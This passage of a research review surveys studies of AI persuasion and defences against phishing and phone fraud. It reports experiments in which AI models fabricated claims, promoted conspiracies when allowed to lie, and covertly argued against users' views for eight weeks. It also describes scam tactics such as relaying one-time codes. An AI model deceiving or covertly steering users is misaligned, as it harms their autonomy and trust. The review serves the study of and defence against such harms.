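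That is a large difference for a small study, and the signals may not explain all of it. Only the chatbot that received them was told to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the other version, so it may simply have argued more firmly. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same instructions but give one of them another person's heartbeat data.

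### Appeals written for the wrong person

A campaign that relies on personal profiles will sometimes get a reader's profile wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the effect of such mismatches with appeals for cancer charities. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each person read six short social media posts and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some suited a very different reader, and some were generic. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts each person saw, and people wrote the rest.

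In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. The second experiment gave a different pattern:

| Second experiment | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

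Readers rated the AI's posts lower when they were based on the wrong profile, but no higher when they were based on the right one. The right profile did raise donations, and the wrong one did not lower them compared with a generic post. Going by the ratings, it would never be worth letting an AI personalise an appeal, but going by these donations, it would be worthwhile even if the profile was right only 4% of the time.

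Caffier and colleagues think personalisation raised donations in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. This can't explain any improvement in the AI's posts, which were the same as in the first experiment. The gain may also be smaller in practice than it looks. Participants saw all six posts together and had a fixed sum to divide, so tailoring could shift money from one post to another without making anyone more generous. The difference in donations between a tailored and a generic post was about a quarter of a cent.

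Wrong profiles made posts written by people only a little less persuasive. Perhaps the human writers adapted their posts less to the profile, so less in them seemed out of place. Wrong profiles hurt the AI's posts more, but still much less than a wrong card number hurts a fraudster's story, perhaps because readers may just think an appeal that assumes the wrong religion was meant for someone else.

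### AI against skilled persuaders

Many experiments compare AI with human writers rather than testing whether personal details help. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people advertisements matched to their personality. Participants preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time and the human one 48.9%. This suggests that AI can tailor an advertisement about as well as a person can, but the study had no generic AI advertisements for comparison, so it can't show whether the tailoring helped.

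*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied widely between studies. Only one of the seven, Salvi's, used personalisation, so the review can't show whether personalisation works. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

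Newer models have done better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chose much stronger human opponents. They ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers. The best performers could win £1,000. In text conversations about British policy, each group moved opinion by this much compared with a chat about something non-political:

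| Human persuaders | Movement in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI was instructed to provide information, and even without a profile of the participant it was more persuasive than people who argued professionally. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were not noticeably more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

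Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

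The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a group's average number of claims predicted its persuasiveness very closely. The limit changed length, speed and claims together, so the experiment doesn't show that the claims were the cause. But it suggests that saying more increases an AI's persuasiveness more than having personal details about the listener does.

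### More claims and more false ones

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more movement in opinion. The effect of using personal information was about the same size as the difference associated with one and a half extra claims. They also had a language model check 466,769 claims by searching the web, and its accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

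Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also picked the combinations of model, training and instructions that they expected to persuade best. Conversations with these combinations contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or roughly 7 inaccurate claims among 15 accurate ones. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about 1 inaccurate claim among 5 accurate ones.

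Those 22 claims have about the same ratio of true to false as the words in the deceptive statements that Loconte and Kleinberg collected, in which people told lies within a true story. But the models were told to persuade, and most were not told to deceive. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and start making them up.

The false claims may not have added to the effect. Settings with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information, and this did not make it more persuasive. That test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

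Participants didn't seem to notice the errors. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. A participant who heard 37 claims in 15 minutes could hardly have checked them, and each one may have made the AI seem more knowledgeable.

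### When the AI is meant to deceive

Experiments with deliberately deceptive AI come closer to testing anchored fabrications. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but the experiment did not test whether a false explanation is more convincing when more of it is true.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) tested an AI that debated people using both invented statistics and personal information about them. Caffier and colleagues list it among the studies that found no benefit from personalisation.

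*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how much truth matters. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

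The researchers then told the AI to provide only accurate information, and it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This may be compatible with the finding by Allen and colleagues that fabrications persuade no better than selective facts. Selected facts can replace lies only when suitable facts exist, and few facts support a false conspiracy theory.

However, telling an AI to be accurate changes more than the proportion of false claims. The AI may also make fewer claims, add qualifications or mention evidence against its own side. None of these experiments kept the number of claims the same and changed only how many were false. To do that, researchers could give every participant 20 claims, make none, 5 or 10 of them false, and ask about each claim separately. Only a design like that could show whether the true claims in an AI's argument make the false ones easier to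 believe.

Some of Costello's other results are more reassuring. A later correction reversed the effect of the pro-conspiracy conversations, and arguments against a conspiracy produced more large changes in belief than arguments for one. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. These became much more accurate after participants heard the case against a conspiracy but changed little after they heard the case for it, perhaps because people are more willing to believe a doubtful claim than to repeat it in public.

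### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, including signing petitions and donating money. But the effects on opinions were a poor guide to the effects on actions, and the fact-filled conversations that work best on opinions did less to make people act. The small gain from personalisation in the 2025 study was in changing opinions, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on behaviour.

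AI can also persuade people to donate money without tailoring its appeal to a profile. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talked to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a chat on another subject, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. However, people could give away at most a pound they had only just received, so the result is weak evidence about larger sums.

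### How long the effect lasts outside a survey

Most of the persuasive effect in these experiments fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 study, participants had kept between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

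The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and stayed for the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

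Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom mention economic policy. It therefore had far fewer chances to make the long, fact-filled arguments that worked in the other experiments.

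The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so the researchers may have measured its effect before it had time to fade. If the 21 points faded as much as the AI's effect did in the 2026 study, about 3 would remain after some months. That would still be more than the covert chatbot achieved, but by a much smaller margin.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. A fraudster depends less on the target raising the right subject, because he starts the conversation and chooses the subject, and he needs the target to believe him only until the money is gone.

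## Training and warnings that ask people to spot deception

Most defences against phishing and scam calls ask people to recognise a deception from the message or conversation itself. Employers train staff to do this, banks publish lists of warning signs, and software adds alerts. Such a defence helps the woman on the telephone only if it makes her better at telling scams from real calls, not just warier of both. The effect must last, and it must change what she does when nobody is testing her. The defence must also work against callers who know true details about her, which few trials have tested.

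### Workplace phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake. This is called *embedded training*. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested it on 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking. Staff received one test email a month for eight months.

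Across ten test emails, Ho and colleagues found that an average of about 12.0% of people in the training groups clicked, compared with 13.8% in the control group. They put the difference at 1.7 percentage points. Click rates depended far more on which email people received. Only 1.8% of staff clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy.

The difference is small partly because people saw a training page only after clicking. About 10% of staff had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. Suppose roughly a third of people in the training groups had seen a page at a typical point in the trial, and the pages had no effect on anyone else. The pages would then have reduced clicking by about 5 percentage points among those who saw them. The smaller overall difference is still the figure that matters to an employer,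 because embedded training reaches people only after they make a mistake.

Most people who reached a training page paid it little attention. Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later test emails than people who received one but didn't finish it. Completing a page of plain text brought no such benefit, so Ho and colleagues doubt that the people who finished the exercise were simply more careful. However, finishing the exercise required answering every question, while finishing the text only required reaching a button at the bottom, so the exercise may have selected more careful people than the text did.

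Staff also had to take a longer course once a year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier and longer study, found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. It followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a test email. This half clicked 3,593 times, while the other half clicked 3,087 times, and they took a dangerous step such as entering a password 27% more often. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack.

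### The lesson and the reminder

A training page teaches people about phishing, but it also tells them that they have just been fooled. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, separated the two in a study of 4,554 employees, who each received three test emails over six weeks. Some employees who failed a test saw a training page. Others received only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which said that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers only people who failed at least one test by taking a dangerous step:

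| After failing a test | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email, no training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email worked at least as well as the training page, although it taught nothing about phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that people fall for phishing more from lack of attention than from lack of knowledge. The results in the last column are uncertain because they represent about ten people in the control group and one or two in each of the other groups. The study was also too short to show how long a reminder's effect lasts.

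If attention is the main problem, quiz scores are a poor measure of training. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 51 students that tested lessons chosen by an AI coach. Students who took these lessons scored 93% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 85% for those who used a commercial course and 82% for those with no training. The researchers didn't test what students did in their own inboxes or what they remembered later. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such gains disappeared within one to five months.

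The page's content may still make some difference. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one test email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that used emotional appeals or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase, while pages that marked the email's suspicious features made it slightly larger. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, the study can't show the effect of clicking alone.

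Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, gave most of 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm either a lecture or a lecture with exercises, then sent everyone one test email. Neither kind of training reliably changed clicks or reports. Their earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), described a study of about 4,000 people in which interactive training raised reporting by 37%. The later result is weaker evidence against training than the paper's title implies, because the control group had only 462 people. Chance alone could have moved that group's click rate by nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

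These field trials counted clicks on fake phishing emails, but none measured how often staff ignored a real email because they suspected it, so we can't tell from the results whether an employee improved like Ruth or became more suspicious like Colin. We also learn little from them about anchored fabrications. Lain and colleagues say that their 2024 test emails contained no data about the recipient, and the vacation email at UC San Diego Health would have applied to anyone who worked there.

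### Why looking for errors fails

Traditional advice tells people to look for spelling mistakes and generic greetings such as "Dear customer". That made sense when many scams had these faults and few real messages did. Suppose that 60% of scams have at least one of these faults, compared with 5% of real messages. Finding a fault then multiplies the odds that a message is a scam by 12, while finding none multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.40 divided by 0.95), which lowers a 50% chance of a scam to about 30%.

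If AI then corrects the spelling and fills in the names, so that only 5% of scams contain such a fault, both ratios become 1. A message without faults still has a 50% chance of being a scam, but someone using the old rule will put it at 30%, which is less accurate than if they had ignored the rule. Similarly, a person who has learned to distrust "Dear customer" may be reassured by seeing their own name, even though any customer list could supply it.

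Rozema and Davis graded their test emails with a scale from NIST, the US standards institute, based on the number of visible faults and how well the message fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the emails with many faults and a poor fit, and 15.0% of those with few faults and a good fit. Faults and fit changed together, so we can't tell from the trial which mattered more, but an attacker with true details can improve both. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, people were also less suspicious of more personalised emails (a correlation of −0.49).

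Checking the details in the fake bank call for errors would turn up nothing. The warning sign is that a stranger wants the woman to move her savings, whether or not he gets the name of the garden centre right. Advice about the request should therefore be more reliable than advice about the wording. A 2017 trial by Matthew Jensen and colleagues offers some support for this. They gave 355 students and staff at an American university either rules for spotting phishing or training to pause and think about the request in a message. Those trained to pause did better in a phishing test ten days later, which included some customised messages. However, ten days is a short time, and the training only helps people who remember to pause.

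### Telephone fraud and consumer education

There is less evidence on training against scam calls. *Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls*, by Hashmi, George and colleagues, describes a 2023 pilot in Lahore in which 100 students received one of two kinds of training. One group practised recognising how scammers exploit authority, using a chatbot with recorded examples. The other attended a general talk about scam calls. Eight days later, someone claiming to work for the university rang each student, said the system had lost their fee records and asked for their father's name.

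Half of the students didn't answer the phone. Of those who did, 10 of 21 in the chatbot group gave the name, compared with 16 of 29 in the other group. The researchers had calculated that they would need 356 people to detect a small effect, so the gap could easily be chance. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether both kinds of training helped or neither did.

Hashmi and colleagues also review a telephone experiment by Jan-Willem Bullee and colleagues, in which an information campaign worked for only about a week. A caller told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and asked them to install software from an unfamiliar website. Of the 26 who had not seen the campaign, 12 complied. Among those called one week after the campaign, only 1 of 11 complied, but among those called after two weeks, 6 of 11 did. The groups were too small to show exactly when the effect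 ended, but the results give little reason to expect one campaign to protect people for long.

According to the same review, a warning up to three months ahead had no effect on the Californian students in the study by Harris and colleagues. However, the study had no unwarned group for comparison, so it cannot establish whether the warning helped, only that warned people can still be fooled. A more immediate warning seems to help, as it did against the automated caller ViKing, though partly by making people more suspicious in general.

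Training may also fail to carry over to a new story. In a study of telemarketing scams that Hashmi and colleagues describe, people were better at recognising the kinds of call used as examples in their training than new kinds. A list of known scams is therefore of limited use against a fraudster who can easily write a new pretext with a language model.

Education about investment fraud has had more encouraging results. In 2022, Jeremy Burke and colleagues, some from the education foundation of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, published randomised trials in which short online lessons made people less susceptible to fraudulent investment offers in an online test. The effect lasted at least three months, but only among people who received a reminder. This fits the workplace evidence that reminders matter. A bank could send reminders cheaply, but each would have to reach the customer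 before the fraudster did, and people may stop reading messages that arrive every few weeks.

### Inoculation

*Inoculation* exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they can recognise it later. It can be a game in which players spread false news, or a short video about a technique such as frightening language. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported seven studies of such videos with nearly 30,000 participants. Viewers became better at recognising the techniques. When the researchers ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, recognition rose by about 5 percentage points. In that test, they asked viewers to name a technique within a day or so after the video, so the result doesn't show whether viewers later believed or shared less misinformation.

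Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham argued in 2023 that two of the best-known games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, mainly made people more suspicious. They reanalysed five earlier studies with signal detection methods, which separate discernment from response bias. When the true and false news items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling the two apart.

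Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, in which Almog Simchon and colleagues applied signal detection methods to 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. The two analyses cover different sets of studies, and the larger one includes videos as well as games. The larger analysis is better evidence that inoculation can work, but it doesn't show that every version does.

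A study of election headlines shows how easily well-meant advice can go wrong. In a pilot with 1,252 Americans, Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore, in *Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?*, compared several kinds of short message with posts about subjects such as burgers and dogs. The table shows how two of them changed belief in headlines, measured on the study's own scale:

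| Message | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Tips on checking sources and motives | −0.019 | −0.108 |
| "Prebunking" messages about how misinformation spreads | −0.053 | −0.041 |

The tips lowered belief in true headlines but had no reliable effect on false ones, so they probably made discernment worse. Prebunking lowered belief in true and false headlines by almost the same amount, which is closer to general suspicion than better discernment. Only the fall for false headlines was statistically reliable, which could make prebunking look more successful than it was. The correction tested on half-truths also lowered belief without improving discernment.

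Even training videos that help people tell true headlines from false ones may not help against a fabrication anchored in true details. The videos teach people to notice features such as emotional language, but a calm caller who reads out a card number doesn't need to use any. A more relevant study would have people practice with fraudulent calls that include accurate personal details, then test whether they can distinguish such calls from a bank's real ones.

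### Labels on AI-written text

In a 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, labels saying who wrote an argument made no reliable difference to how far it changed readers' minds. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some saw a label crediting it to an expert AI model, others saw a label crediting it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate they thought the argument was.

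Readers may have been right not to react much, because an AI label doesn't show whether an argument is sound. A real bank can use AI to write an accurate message, and scammers can write their messages without it. A label could still help someone decide whether they are really talking to a friend. But fraudsters have no reason to add one, and people who get used to labels might assume a human wrote any message without one.

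### Warnings from colleagues and software

An employee who spots a phishing email can protect coworkers by reporting it. In their 2021 study, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for this, and employees kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within 5 minutes. The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, probably including one in the first 5 minutes. Only 68% of reports were accurate, but the false alarms created little work because software sorted most of them and the security team had to judge only one or two a day.

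Reporting works best when many people receive the same message. If each employee gets a different one, a report of one fake conference invitation may not help the company find the other messages, unless they share a sender or a link. Personal details may also reduce the number of reports, as they did in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

Lain and colleagues also tested warning banners above suspicious emails. Employees who saw no banner clicked on the test emails 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short banner and 1,289 times for those whose banner listed reasons for suspicion. Either banner cut clicks by about two thirds, far more than any of the training did, and the difference between the two banners could be chance. But the company put banners only on test emails, so employees could learn that a banner always meant phishing. If legitimate emails often carried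 banners too, people might start to ignore them.

A banner also depends on software flagging the email as suspicious. The filter at the university in Braunschweig missed nearly all of the test messages, so it would have warned almost no one.

Language models may do better. Heiding and colleagues used two models from 2024 to judge how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It caught all 51 personalised, AI-written emails prepared for real participants. The ten it missed were all among 53 ordinary phishing emails from online collections. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught only 15% of the 51 personalised emails and wrongly flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate ones.

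Claude's result is promising for detecting anchored fabrications, because true details didn't stop it from noticing that something was wrong. However, it often gave the sender's address as a reason, and the researchers had sent their emails from their own domain. An attacker using a colleague's hacked account would not leave that clue. Eighteen real emails are also too few to measure false alarms. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of real emails would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. In an inbox with 990 real emails and 10 scams, that model would raise about 150 false alarms.

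For telephone calls, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained small language models on transcripts of 571 Korean scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. They compared these models with commercial ones that had no special training. The paper gives false alarms as a share of all the conversations tested. Only about half of those were genuine, so the share of genuine conversations that set off an alarm is about twice as high. The last column here assumes that 1 call in 100 is a scam:

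| Model | Scams flagged | Genuine conversations flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | nearly 100% | 20% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | nearly 100% | 58% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | nearly 100% | 66% | 2% |
| Best specially trained model | 98% | 2% | 33% |

The best trained model was much better than the commercial ones at telling scams from genuine conversations, but training didn't always have this effect. On average, the seven trained models flagged only about 5% of genuine conversations but missed about a quarter of the scams, so part of the effect of training on some of them was to make them less likely to flag conversations of either kind. All the genuine conversations involved a real police officer summoning someone, so the results may not apply to calls from a bank.

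Kim and colleagues then tested whether alerts would make listeners more suspicious. They played a scam call to 98 people, who knew the caller might be a real prosecutor or a scammer. One group heard the call without alerts, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third received an AI prediction of the scammer's next words at each of five stages. At the request for financial information, average suspicion was 5.2 without alerts, 6.0 with the single warning and 6.3 with the predictions. At the last stage, the averages were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7.

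The alerts kept suspicion high when it would otherwise have fallen, but the AI's running predictions added little to one well-timed warning. Nobody in the experiment heard a genuine prosecutor, so we can't tell from it whether the alerts helped people distinguish real prosecutors from fake ones. The scammer was a recording and couldn't respond to the alerts. Kim and colleagues point out that a real scammer might answer a warning with forged court documents. The fake bank caller could tell the woman that criminals had tampered with her phone and to expect false alerts. A warning would then seem to support his story.

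## Checks that do not depend on spotting the deception

A woman who gets a call saying that someone is stealing from her bank account doesn't have to work out whether the caller is lying. She can hang up, call the number printed on her bank card and ask what is happening to her account. If the theft is real, the bank can deal with it on that call. This is an *independent check*, which means verifying a request through a channel that the person making it did not supply. It doesn't depend on how convincing the caller is, because a good story, a familiar voice and true details don't change the bank's records.

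Such checks can still fail. The deceiver may control more of the channel than the target realises, or the target may stop halfway.

### Calling back

Krebs on Security (2020) describes a man it calls Mitch, who had worked in security at a large technology company and followed only half of the rule. One Friday in April 2020, a woman rang him from what looked like his bank's number and said the bank had detected fraud on his account. Mitch knew that criminals can fake a number, so he logged in to his account while she talked. He found several weeks of unauthorised charges, including two recent $800 cash withdrawals in Florida. The woman asked for no personal details and promised him a refund and a new card.

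Everything Mitch checked was true, apparently because the criminals had caused it. He and his bank later concluded that thieves had copied his card and PIN, probably at a shop or petrol station. The thieves could then withdraw his money and phone to warn him about it. The withdrawals anchored their story in a true detail that he could confirm on the bank's website.

On Saturday Mitch got another call, and this time something seemed wrong. He put the caller on hold and rang his bank from a second phone. He asked the bank's representative to confirm that the bank was also talking to him on the other line. The representative found another active call with Mitch, but it came from an accomplice posing as him. Reassured, Mitch went back to the original caller and read out a one-time code the bank had just texted him. The accomplice used the code to send $9,800 out of his account, though the bank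 later reversed the transfer.

Mitch reached the real bank, and its representative answered him honestly. But he asked whether the bank was on another call with him, and the criminals controlled the answer by calling the bank and posing as him. If he had asked whether the bank had called him, or what fraud it had found, the representative would have answered from the bank's own records. Hanging up on the criminals would also have protected him, because he would then have had nobody but the bank to read the code to.

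He had other warnings. When the caller asked for his address, he told her to say it first, and she gave the address of the house he grew up in. He put this down to inexperience. His girlfriend, who was listening, thought the whole thing sounded like "bullshit".

Some readers of the article wondered whether a customer could reverse the test by making the caller read out the code first. One explained how a criminal caller with an accomplice could get past this. The accomplice asks the bank to read out a code, the caller repeats it to the customer, and the customer reads back the next one. The customer and the bank then each believe they have verified the other. A well-designed system prevents this by never showing the code to bank staff, but the customer can't tell whether the bank's system works that way.

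The number must also come from a safe source. The one on a bank card is safer than one from a web search. Another reader's father was setting up a printer when he landed on a fake support page and ended up on the phone with the people behind it. He became suspicious before he gave them control of his computer.

A single case can't show how often people follow the rule. In the experiment with ViKing, the automated caller, a fifth of participants suggested an email or a colleague instead of giving away the secret. That is only a hint, because suggesting another channel is easier than using one, and an email from the caller wouldn't be an independent check. Researchers could test this better by telling people to call back, having someone ring them with accurate personal details, and counting how many complete the check.

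Calling back also works only if there is someone honest to call. It helps when the scammer is impersonating a bank, an employer or a sister, but in a romance scam or one involving an invented investment firm, the only number leads back to the criminal.

### Code words

A family can agree on a word in advance and ask for it whenever a caller claims to be a relative in trouble. An office can do the same for urgent payment requests. A criminal may be able to clone a sister's voice from recordings and find her employer online, but neither source would contain a word the family agreed on in person.

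Suppose the real sister would remember the word 80% of the time, even when upset, and an impostor would guess it 1% of the time. If the woman starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the caller is her sister, the right word raises this to 99%. A wrong answer lowers it to 17%, which still leaves a real chance that her sister is in trouble and has forgotten the word. The woman should then ring her sister's usual number.

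The word should not be a fact about the family, such as a pet's name, because facts can make poor secrets. Using Google's login records, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* that questions about facts such as a secondary email address stopped 73% of automated attempts to break into accounts, but as few as 10% of attempts that began with phishing, because phishers often collect personal information along with the password.

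A code word can also leak. An impostor could ring the sister first, pretend to be the woman and ask what their word was. The person receiving the request should always ask for the word and never offer it. In an office, former employees may also remember the word.

The 14 participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* favoured a code word, but we can't tell from their opinion how many families would choose one, remember it a year later and think to ask for it while frightened.

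### Reading what others say about a source

Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar website almost at once to find out what others say about it, a practice called *lateral reading*. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether schools could teach it. Teachers in an urban school district gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material.

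The abstract in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* calls the trial cluster-randomised, meaning that chance decided which groups of students got the lessons. But an earlier abstract describes a matched comparison, in which the groups would be more likely to have differed from the start. Other evidence also suggests that people can learn the skill. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites earlier work in which classroom teaching helped students from middle school to college.

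Lateral reading could be useful even when every stated fact is true, because it involves checking who is speaking and what the speaker has left out. If the woman searched for what happens when thieves use a stolen card, she would probably learn about the refund that the insurance salesman didn't mention. Wineburg told Stanford Graduate School of Education that most young people are more gullible than they think about websites with hidden agendas, and every sentence on such a site may well be accurate. Students judged credibility better overall, but that doesn't show they improved on material of this kind.

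The method can also give people false reassurance. The vaccine headline that did so much harm on Facebook came from a respected news outlet, so a search for the source would have made readers trust it more. Similarly, if a fake invitation names a real conference, a search will confirm that the conference exists. The target needs to check the request instead, so searching for "safe account" is more useful than searching for the name of the bank.

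### Logins that refuse to work on a false site

A *security key* is a small device that proves who is logging in, and a *passkey* does the same job using a phone or computer. Each holds a separate secret for each website, tied to the site's exact address. When the woman logs in, her browser passes on the address she is really visiting, and the key responds only if it has a secret for that address. If a convincing email takes her to a copy of her bank's website, the key won't respond, so the thief can't log in even if she believes the email completely.

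A code from a text message or an app offers less protection, because she can type it into any page. The false site can then pass it on to the real one within seconds.

Doerfler and colleagues examined what happened when real attackers met Google's login checks in 2018. They separated ordinary phishing from targeted attacks, many of which involved spear phishing. The figures for security keys come from TechRadar's *Google proves that recovery numbers are crucial for account security*:

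| Login check | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

Codes let through 4% of mass phishing attempts but 24% of targeted attacks. For prompts, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A check that works well against mass phishing may therefore do much worse against someone who has chosen a particular victim, though targeted attackers may be more skilled as well as better informed. Doerfler and colleagues didn't always know which techniques the attackers had used, and they had only 453 login challenges from targeted attacks, compared with 50,867 from phishing. The 100% block rate for security keys could rest on very few attempts. If 30 attackers had tried and all failed, the true success rate for attackers could still be as high as about 10%.

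Stronger login checks also inconvenience honest users. In Google's data, 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when given a login challenge, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone available.

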